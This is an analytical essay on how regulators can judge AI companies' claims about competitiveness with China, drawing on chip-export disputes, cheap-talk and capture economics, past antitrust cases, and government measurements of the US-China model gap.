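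Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, four days after the board announced an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, so he testified to the Senate in December as the former chief executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected that China had recruited an executive of Megaspeed, a chip buyer under investigation for smuggling, partly to influence Nvidia's position on sales to China. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* stresses that no public finding has established this and that no public evidence shows Huang knowingly took part. Nvidia's business interest is enough to explain its position, since a company that once had 95% of a market would want to keep it, and Kress was already making the case for doing so in 2023.

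On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China, although it still held licences. Harvey Jones, the new chairman, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Two days later new American rules took effect that require a licence when a Chinese company has a foreign manufacturer make advanced chips for it, and that limit Chinese access to such chips in data centres abroad. The H200 rule remained, with Bessent's support, so at the start of December 2026 Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to China, but it was not shipping any. Rendall and colleagues see the decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

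Events have not fully vindicated either company. Huang predicted that sales would keep China dependent, but Beijing rationed the chips, though it could have had many more. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 of them sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. This fits Amodei's view that China will build its own industry whatever America sells. It also fits Huang's complaint that the controls had already taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. "I think we made a mistake, and this mistake is hard to unwind," he said in an interview quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. Nobody can observe how China would have acted without the 2022 controls. But if Beijing lets in only a small number of chips, the sales do less harm than Amodei feared and less good than Huang hoped.

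Amodei's argument also has a commercial side. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that allied democracies build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for supporting democracy. Such a policy would hold back the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's, and leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. Sacks, who favoured exporting chips, had a conflict of interest too, because he was an investor in technology companies.

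### When companies ask for limits

Executives sometimes ask for things that seem bad for their business, as Amodei and Lehane did in September 2026 when they called for limits on the pace of development. Their companies had previously taken nearly the opposite view. In 2023, Abiri notes, Amodei told the Senate that pausing American AI would only "hand over its power" to adversaries, and in its 2025 submission OpenAI preferred voluntary arrangements. Lehane explained that AI had recently become much more capable, and an honest adviser would change position after news like that.

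But by 2026 the two companies also had more to protect. A slowdown that binds everyone keeps the leaders ahead and lets them earn money from existing models before paying for the next ones. Any testing requirement would burden smaller competitors more. Warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful also advertises the product. Zuckerberg, whose models trail theirs, had argued against delay a month earlier, as one would expect if each company wanted the rule that suited its position.

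However, OpenAI and Anthropic have persuaded investors to pay for rapid growth, and a real slowdown would disappoint those investors. Amodei and Lehane also have a good reason to ask for a rule instead of stopping on their own, because a developer that stops alone loses its place while the others continue. But for the same reason, a company that asks for a rule gives up nothing until a government accepts the request. A better test of sincerity would be whether the company then supported a specific limit that delayed its own next model.

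OpenAI was more specific on November 30. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

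Tight limits under the proposal could cost OpenAI a great deal, since it would have to hold back models it had already paid to train. But the proposal could also help the company. The limits would move over time, so the first might lie above anything OpenAI planned to build soon. The laboratories would agree on the limits among themselves, which might persuade Congress that stricter ones were unnecessary. OpenAI had also chosen a measure it knew well, having published its own record on a closely related one eight days earlier. Brockman's political fund opposes policies it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI. He can consistently want both an agreed limit and a lead over China, but a legislator would want to know which he would give up if they conflicted.

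Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. A developer could then keep its model's perplexity above the limit while the model became far more capable.

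Anthropic would have a motive to criticise a competitor's measure even if it were a good one. A limit on perplexity would hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI if Anthropic relies more on ordinary training, in which case Kaplan's objection protects his company. If Anthropic relies more on reinforcement learning, he was arguing against a rule that would have favoured it. The companies haven't published enough about their methods for outsiders to tell which is true. Regardless of Kaplan's motives, an independent tester could check his objection by comparing how well models with similar perplexity, measured on the same text, write software or find security flaws. If the differences are large, Kaplan is right.

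### What bias would look like

Every statement in these disputes can be read as serving the person who made it, so it is tempting to dismiss them all. That would be a mistake. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain has a motive, but the motive doesn't make sunshine any more likely. If he forecasts rain every morning, his customers should ignore him and look at the sky. A company's warning works the same way. When the company would have given it whether or not it was true, the warning leaves the listener no wiser than before, and the question has to be settled with other evidence. (Economists have modelled exactly how much can be learned from an adviser of this kind.)

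One statement can't show whether a company's warnings follow the evidence or its business interests, but a series of them can. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that every export licence application from Nvidia and AMD stated that the chips carried a low risk of diversion to someone else. Many of Nvidia's applications listed firms that might install the systems, and New York Times reporters who visited the Chinese offices of two of these firms found them empty. Most of the applications may have been accurate, but an assurance that appears on all of them can't help an official pick out the risky ones. OpenAI's 2025 submission has the same weakness. If a company uses competition with China to support every item on its list, that argument doesn't help the government decide which items matter most.

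A company would also show bias if it told different audiences different things. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so what they tell investors is a useful check on what they tell governments. Kress's 2023 warning passes this check, because she told investors both that the long-term loss would be serious and that the immediate one would not. Nvidia did less well in November 2026, when it gave no public reason for ending H200 sales, although on Huang's theory ending them should have hurt the United States as well as the company. Meta also speaks through a trade association. Zuckerberg wants to keep the chip controls, while the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Meta among others, has opposed strengthening them. An association can't reflect every member's view, but a senator hearing from both might reasonably ask Meta which position it supports.

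Another sign that a company's warning follows its business is that no evidence could disprove it. If China buys American chips, Huang can say that it is becoming dependent on them, and if it refuses, he can blame the export controls that came first. He may be right in both cases, but then sales figures can't count against his claim. He could make it testable by saying in advance how many chips China would have to refuse, and for how long, before he dropped it.

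Anyone looking for these patterns also has to count the statements that don't fit them. Anthropic's support for chip controls has hardly changed under two presidents, even when it annoyed the second. That might show conviction, but Anthropic's commercial interest hardly changed either, so cases in which its interest and its argument conflicted are more revealing. In one, Anthropic gave up revenue, by Amodei's account, when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In another, however, it warned the White House in March 2025 that authoritarian regimes were courting American AI companies, and four months later Amodei wrote a memo in favour of seeking Gulf money.

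## What a regulator can learn from a party with a stake

Anthropic's record is mixed, and an official who must decide on a regulation this month can't wait for a longer record. She can still use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a single warning should change her view.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed testing rule would make the country lose its lead. A developer that dislikes the rule then warns her that it would. She estimates that such a company would give this warning 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 rules like this one, the danger would be real for 200, and the company would warn about 190 of those. It would also warn about 640 of the other 800. Only 190 of its 830 warnings would be right, so hearing one raises her estimate from 20% to about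 23%.

Suppose instead that the warning comes from a company that sells safety tests to developers and would lose business if she dropped the rule. It would warn her 70% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Over the same 1,000 rules, it gives 140 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so its warning raises her estimate to about 64%. The testing company misses more real dangers than the developer does, but it seldom warns when there is no danger. The ratio between the two percentages determines how much a warning raises her estimate, and it is 7 for the testing company and about 1.2 for the developer.

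The regulator would learn more from the developer's silence than from its warning. The developer stays quiet about 160 of the harmless rules but only 10 of the dangerous ones, so if it didn't object to this rule, her estimate of the chance that the rule is dangerous should fall to about 6%.

These percentages are invented. A real official would have to estimate them from how the company reacted to earlier rules, which is hard when a veto leaves the warnings untested, as happened with SB 1047.

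### How much talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a well-informed speaker uses cheap talk with a listener who wants something slightly different, the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) derives the standard example.

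In a simple model, the true harm a rule does to the national lead is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Only the company knows this number. The regulator chooses how lenient to be, on the same scale, and wants leniency to equal the true harm. The company wants leniency to exceed the true harm by a fixed amount, *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the leniency chosen and the leniency it wanted.

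Let *b* be 0.1. If the regulator believed any figure the company gave, a company that knew the cost was 0.4 would report 0.5 and get what it wanted. A regulator who understood this would subtract 0.1, the company would then add 0.2, and the reported figures would soon mean nothing.

A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the company says only "low" or "high", and the regulator takes "low" to mean a cost below some cutoff, *c*. Hearing "low", she chooses the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. Hearing "high", she chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The company will report honestly if, when the cost is exactly *c*, it likes both choices equally. That happens when the leniency it wants, *c* + *b*, lies halfway between them, which gives

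*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the regulator chooses 0.15 if the company says "low" and 0.65 if it says "high". A company that knows the cost is 0.2 wants leniency of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits that the cost is low. There can be at most two honest messages here, because three would require *b* to be below 1/12. When *b* reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0, every company says "high", and the regulator does best to ignore the message and choose 0.5.

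So a regulator can learn something from a mildily biased company, but only in broad terms. She learns more when the company admits that a rule would cost it little than when it complains, because "low" places the cost within a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. The company's bias also hurts the company. Two messages cut the regulator's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031, and the company's average loss falls by the same amount. A company that doesn't yet know the facts therefore has reason to want a way of proving them.

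The calculation assumes that the regulator knows the size of the bias and that the company wants a stricter rule when the true cost is lower. Some companies want as little regulation as possible whatever the facts are, so a regulator learns nothing from their statements about a single rule.

Even a party with a stake may be worth asking for a comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants only to make a sale, so its praise for both goods is worthless, but it has no reason to lie about which is better. If it names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both parties gain. An official who could drop one of two rules might ask a developer which does more damage to the national lead. This works only if the developer doesn't care which rule is dropped. Wolitzky doubts that the result would hold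 if the seller had even a slight preference, and a developer choosing between a copyright limit and a safety report would probably name whichever cost it more.

### What makes a claim worth more

An official can learn much more from interested parties when she can check their records. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines this case. Suppose a testing rule would delay releases by 2 to 30 days, depending on the developer, and each developer has logs that prove its own figure. A developer facing a 30-day delay will show its logs. The official can then assume that any developer that withholds its logs faces a shorter delay, so one facing 25 days will show its logs too, and so on down the scale. In the end, only the developers with the shortest delays withhold their logs, and the official can infer this from their silence.

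To learn from a company with a stake, an official must be sceptical and know what the company wants and which records it holds. Milgrom and Roberts found that hearing from competing parties does not generally make up for a lack of that knowledge. She can also infer less from a company's silence when it may not have the information, so she can't assume the worst every time an executive does not recall a figure, as happened with Huang and the Megaspeed sales.

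Advisers with opposing biases help when nobody can check the facts. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) considers a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and a long debate in which they can rebut each other may then bring out the whole truth. Officials have such a pair in Nvidia and Anthropic on chip sales, but have had more trouble finding one among the developers on state AI laws. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* describes rival companies supporting a federal override of those laws even without an adequate federal framework to replace them.

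Warnings from five developers that dislike a rule may add less evidence than they seem to. If each developer warns at the same 95% and 80% rates as the developer above, and each decides independently whether to warn, their five warnings together raise the official's estimate only from 20% to about 37%, well short of what the testing company achieved alone. If a trade association drafted all five warnings, she should count them as one.

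Wolitzky describes a harsher way to use two advisers who know the same facts. The decision maker tells both that if their reports differ, she will do something they both hate. Each then expects the other to tell the truth and has no reason to lie. Wolitzky concedes that such an option may not exist. An agency would also struggle to defend in court a rule it chose because two companies disagreed. The threat fails if the advisers agree on a false story beforehand.

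A costly signal is an act or statement that would harm the speaker too much to be worthwhile if the claim behind it were false. Spending money does not by itself meet that test. Brockman's political fund shows how much its donors want lighter rules, but they might want them just as much if the rules posed no danger to America's lead. Small sums reveal even less. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, the economist Kartik studied speakers who can publicly waste money to back up their words. He proved that as the amount they can waste shrinks towards zero, they can convey only what the most informative cheap talk would.

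A developer could make its prediction about a rule more credible by accepting a penalty that applies only if the prediction is wrong. For instance, one that expects a rule to shrink the American lead might agree to a longer testing period if the lead has not shrunk a year after the rule takes effect. Both sides would need to agree in advance on how to measure the lead, and even then it could change for reasons unrelated to the rule.

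Penalties for false statements are a legal version of the same idea. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, also by Kartik, notes that most theory covers either speakers who can't lie or speakers who can lie without penalty, which is called cheap talk. Most testimony to a legislature falls somewhere in between. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, another Kartik paper, shows that as the penalty for misreporting becomes small, the result comes arbitrarily close to cheap talk. Suppose an exaggeration saves a company $100 million, the fine is $10 million and investigators catch one exaggeration in ten. The expected fine is only $1 million, so the company will exaggerate. Penalties work on claims about past delays, staff hours and customers, but they don't work well on forecasts, because nobody can show that "China will overtake us" was false on the day an executive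 said it.

A regulator needs evidence that is harder to produce for a party that has misbehaved. For example, an honest developer already has engineering logs, but a dishonest one would have to invent months of consistent entries. The evidence need not be impossible to fake, and Sanchirico argues in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* that unfakeable evidence is unlikely to be the best choice even where it exists. However, the advantage of evidence like logs disappears if forgery becomes easy, and AI models that write convincing documents in minutes are making it easier.

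### When the listener is part of the problem

The economist George Stigler (1971) had a less flattering view of regulators than these examples, in which the official wants the truth and only lacks information. He treated regulation as something that industries demand and the political process supplies, and tried to explain how relatively small groups obtain it. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A licence that keeps out new competitors is the classic example. He also allowed, in the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reproduces, that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry.

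This became the theory of regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A largely admiring essay in ProMarket says his most famous line overstates the case. It surely does, since governments also impose rules that industries oppose to the end.

Later writers identified ways an industry can capture an honest regulator. Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its leaders, move in the same social circles or see themselves as the same kind of people. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use "information capture"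 more broadly, to include setting the agenda and withholding facts.

The Bayesian example shows how much a shared outlook can matter. Suppose the official so admires the developer's engineers that she thinks they would give a false warning only 10% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. The same warning now raises her estimate to about 70% instead of 23%. Nobody has bribed her or lied to her about the rule, and her arithmetic is correct. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise stresses that capture need not be corrupt.

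AI policy seems especially exposed to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the conditions that encourage capture: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Lawmakers who recognise their ignorance look for experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, and the examples included companies' claims that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China. Nine interviewees mentioned companies managing information, usually by withholding it, and only one mentioned companies swamping officials with it. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their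 main fear was weak rules or none, the reverse of Stigler's classic case, in which companies use rules against competitors. Only three interviewees discussed that use of rules. The interviews are a good guide to what informed people worried about, but they took place before most of the events that would test those worries.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, which suggests to Tran and colleagues that companies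 leave formal evidence to the associations that represent them.

The study concludes that comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. That seems right for Wagner's version, in which companies bury the regulator in technical detail. But the study counted citations, so it would have missed an unpublished figure from a company's own records, which may be the most useful thing a company can supply. Companies can also influence officials through lobbyists, hearings and the press. If anything, the finding suggests that businesses ask officials to take more on trust than other commenters do.

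In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they class as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, including lobbying, breaches of existing law and misleading public campaigns. "National interest" was among the three most common justifications. Competitiveness appeared in 12 articles, and in eight of those a government also repeated the industry's framing.

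These counts need careful interpretation. A quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built around regulation and capture. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers of each article had chosen identical labels for only 21 of the 100 articles and shared no label for 35. Birhane and colleagues also say that their results don't show whether these mechanisms changed any regulation. A government may repeat an industry's argument because the industry has captured the government or because the argument is sound.

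That ambiguity makes capture hard to prove. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without being the result of capture. Even an agency's references to a company's comment prove little. Tran and colleagues summarise a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of such references came with no change to the binding text.

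An accusation of regulatory capture can be self-serving too. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes companies that oppose a rule by claiming their competitors have captured the regulator, much as Sacks did with Anthropic. Groups outside the AI industry could also capture a regulator. The private governance paper names schools, health care, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose income AI threatens, and any of them might want a regulator to slow AI down for reasons unrelated to safety.

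### Questions for any competitiveness claim

Suppose a developer tells an official that a 30-day test before each release would hand China the lead. She could ask:

- What did I believe before this meeting, and how often has this company said the same about rules that turned out to be harmless?
- Which part of the claim does the company know at first hand, and which part is a guess about China?
- What records would exist if the delay were real, and if the company hasn't shown them to me, why not?
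- If I could drop only one of the rules it opposes, which would it choose, and is that simply the one that costs it most?
- Who would lose if I believed the claim, and have I heard their reply? If every company in the industry agrees, who outside it knows enough to object?
- What will the company forfeit if the claim proves false, and is that more than it gains if I believe it today?
- Would I find this persuasive from a company I disliked, or one that I had no hope of working for?

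## How regulators have tested claims about competitiveness

Long before AI, officials had to weigh warnings that enforcing competition law against a large firm would weaken the country. Three well-known cases are old enough to compare those warnings with what happened.

### Telephones, modems and trains

In 1981 the Justice Department was suing to break up AT&T, which owned most of America's local telephone lines, its main long-distance network and its largest maker of telephone equipment. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that AT&T ran the most important communications network for the country's strategic forces, and his deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked the attorney general to have the case dismissed. They argued that one company could plan the whole network and repair it quickly after an attack, while several companies might fail to work together.

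A similar argument had helped AT&T before. In 1953 Charles Wilson, by then secretary of defense, told the attorney general that an earlier suit threatened the company's defence work. He relied on material from AT&T. Three years later the Justice Department settled the suit on terms that let AT&T keep its equipment maker.

In 1981, however, the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, refused to give way. That September, Judge Harold Greene ruled that the government's evidence, unless rebutted, showed years of illegal conduct by AT&T. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies. The settlement met the Pentagon's objection by requiring those companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

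The break-up of AT&T took effect in 1984, and military communications did not collapse. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by about a fifth. American equipment makers did less well in the long run. AT&T's manufacturing business became Lucent, which merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and by the late 2010s no American company was a leading supplier of mobile networks. Many later decisions contributed to that decline, and the Pentagon had warned about emergencies rather than manufacturing. The Pentagon had identified a real need, but keeping the monopoly was only one way to meet it.

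The warning about Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, was never tested in this way. The Federal Trade Commission sued the company in 2017. In May 2019 Judge Lucy Koh ruled that Qualcomm had used its dominance in modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, to charge too much for its patents. She ordered it to renegotiate its existing licences and offer patent licences to competing chip makers. When Qualcomm asked an appeals court to suspend the order, the Justice Department supported the company and submitted statements from defence and energy officials. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, warned that weakening Qualcomm even briefly could endanger American leadership in 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. Officials feared that China's Huawei would dominate 5G.

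Lord's statement came after the trial, so nobody cross-examined her on how much revenue the order would cost Qualcomm or how much research the company would cut. The appeals court suspended most of the order, noting that the government was divided. In August 2020 the court reversed Koh's ruling on antitrust grounds, without deciding whether Lord was right about 5G. Qualcomm remained a leader in modem chips, but this doesn't confirm her prediction, because the parts of the order she feared never took effect.

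The European Commission tested a claim about competitiveness when Siemens and Alstom proposed to merge their train businesses. The companies and the German and French governments said Europe needed a champion to compete with CRRC, the Chinese state-owned firm that is the world's largest train maker. The Commission checked where CRRC and other Chinese suppliers had actually competed. It found that none had ever taken part in a signalling tender in Europe or delivered a very-high-speed train outside China, and it saw no prospect of their entering the European market in the foreseeable future. It concluded that the merger would leave European railways with too little choice of signalling systems and very-high-speed trains, and blocked it in February 2019.

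CRRC's very-high-speed trains began carrying passengers in Indonesia in 2023, so the company was closer to exporting them than its record suggested. The Commission's forecast was more accurate for Europe, where CRRC mostly pursued orders for slower trains. In 2024 it withdrew a bid in Bulgaria after the Commission began investigating its subsidies. That investigation addressed the merger supporters' complaint about unfair Chinese competition without removing a European competitor. Alstom, which had stayed separate from Siemens, needed new capital in 2024, but its trouble came largely from contracts it acquired when it bought Bombardier's train business in 2021 and had little to do with CRRC.

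### What the export control process asks for

The US Commerce Department can collect claims about how export controls affect competitiveness through public comment. It publishes a proposed rule, or one already in force, and anyone may respond by a deadline. Congress has exempted most export rules from the usual duty to take comments and from the court review that pushes other agencies to answer serious objections. A chip maker can therefore claim without evidence that a rule will cause it to lose a market to Huawei, and Commerce can ignore the comment without explaining why. Publishing comments at least lets competitors and critics reply.

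Commerce's export control bureau also has technical advisory committees, which draw most of their members from companies whose products the bureau controls. They advise on matters such as which performance threshold would separate an ordinary chip from a dangerous one, and they can discuss sensitive information in closed sessions. Officials can question a member who makes a doubtful claim, which they can't do with a written comment. But no rule requires the member to prove the claim, and outsiders can't rebut claims made in closed sessions.

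A foreign availability assessment requires much more. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A company, or one of the advisory committees, asserts that buyers in a restricted country can already get a comparable product from a source outside the United States.
2. It submits supporting evidence, such as catalogues, technical manuals, test results or records of sales.
3. Commerce consults other agencies and checks whether buyers can really obtain the product, whether its quality is comparable, and whether there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
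4. If the answer to all three is yes, Commerce lifts the control, unless the president decides that national security requires keeping it.

The industry association SEMI used this procedure for plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into chips. The Commerce Department agreed in 2015 that a Chinese manufacturer could supply comparable machines, and the government later removed the control. In 2023 it restricted some etching machines again as part of a wider effort to slow Chinese chipmaking. The 2015 finding could show only that the old control no longer worked, which left open whether slowing China's whole chip industry was a sensible aim.

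Regulators could use the procedure to check whether Chinese chips match the H200 and whether there are enough of them. Alibaba's large requests for American chips suggest that there were not enough. Huang's case for selling chips to China also includes the claim that American sales would keep China dependent, which the procedure couldn't test because it is a prediction about how Beijing will respond.

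### Measuring the gap

Officials can also test AI models themselves. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or sets of tasks that testers can score, covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek lets anyone download the model, so CAISI could run it on rented chips without the company's help. CAISI committed to all nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained models on the questions.

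CAISI then combined the scores with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. If *p* is the chance that the model solves the task, then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − δ.

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulty of tasks from 16 benchmarks by finding the values that best fit all the results. It put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in time, CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability to DeepSeek V4 and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight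 months earlier.

The gap in ability between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 varies by task, so a single overall score can't show it fully. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language, the two models scored 44% and 78%.

The estimated gap shrank with the next major Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. Its hacking ability matched that of one released four months earlier.

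Kimi K3 followed in July. The day after its release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had come first in a comparison of how well models build web pages, and in a broader ranking it beat the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, David Sacks argued that the latest Chinese progress showed the United States must avoid excessive regulation.

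A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different picture of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 turned none of them into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the model, which anyone can now download, is a real threat to small, poorly defended networks.

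These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, so they don't refute the claim that Kimi K3 builds excellent web pages, but they do undermine the claim that it erased the American lead in general. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that its general ranking also fell, from third in the world in July to ninth by September on one index of model intelligence.

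### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates come from UK AISI's work on hacking, from an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. UK AISI and Epoch AI compare open models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with America because the best open models are Chinese.

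| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | The same model, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 at hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on its index | 4 months on average |
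| China Daily, October 2026 | The best Chinese and American models | Around 3% |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. DeepSeek's figures may be accurate, and CAISI reproduced one of them. But a developer that selects its own benchmarks can leave out the ones it does badly on, so officials should treat a missing score much as they would treat missing logs. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train it on the answers.

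The 3% figure measures the gap between the models' scores rather than how far one trails the other in time, so it may make the models look closer than they are, as may the narrow score gaps that Abiri cites.

CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. The article points out that CAISI's results showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant. But two months later CAISI reported a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, a result that an agency determined to flatter American companies would have had reason not to publish. CAISI also publishes its method and most of its scores, so outsiders can repeat much of its work.

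The results differ again when models are compared on cost. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on both cost and performance. By May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. List prices would have been a poor guide, because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it writes far more words to solve a problem. The results also depend on which American model is used for comparison. Axios found Kimi K3 40% cheaper, but it used a former American flagship rather than a small model.

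Adoption is harder to measure, because people may use a Chinese model without knowing it. The Decoder notes that the American company Cursor built its coding model on top of a Chinese one, so a count of Cursor's customers would include them only as users of an American product. Adoption can also be low but growing quickly. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek trailed American models in adoption but was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese AI.

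An official should therefore ask which gap a company's claim depends on. The hacking tests matter most for a claim about cyberattacks, while price and adoption matter most for one about world markets. None of these figures directly measures how a safety rule would affect competitiveness, because they compare released models. A rule that delays a release by a month may still let the developer keep training and using the model internally. America's lead in released models would then shrink by a month, but its research lead might not shrink at all.

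### The distillation dispute

American developers say that Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying them through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models. But in February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate that Anthropic's report was the most detailed that any of the leading companies had released.

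The companies claimed that the copying happened and that it explains much of China's progress. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, examined the second claim in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which Lambert considers too few to have had more than a negligible effect on its next model. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Lambert estimates that these came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since his own team used about 20 billion in a comparable stage of training. But he doubts that distillation was crucial, because training on another model's answers can make a model worse, and the most advanced training now requires a model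 to learn from its own attempts.

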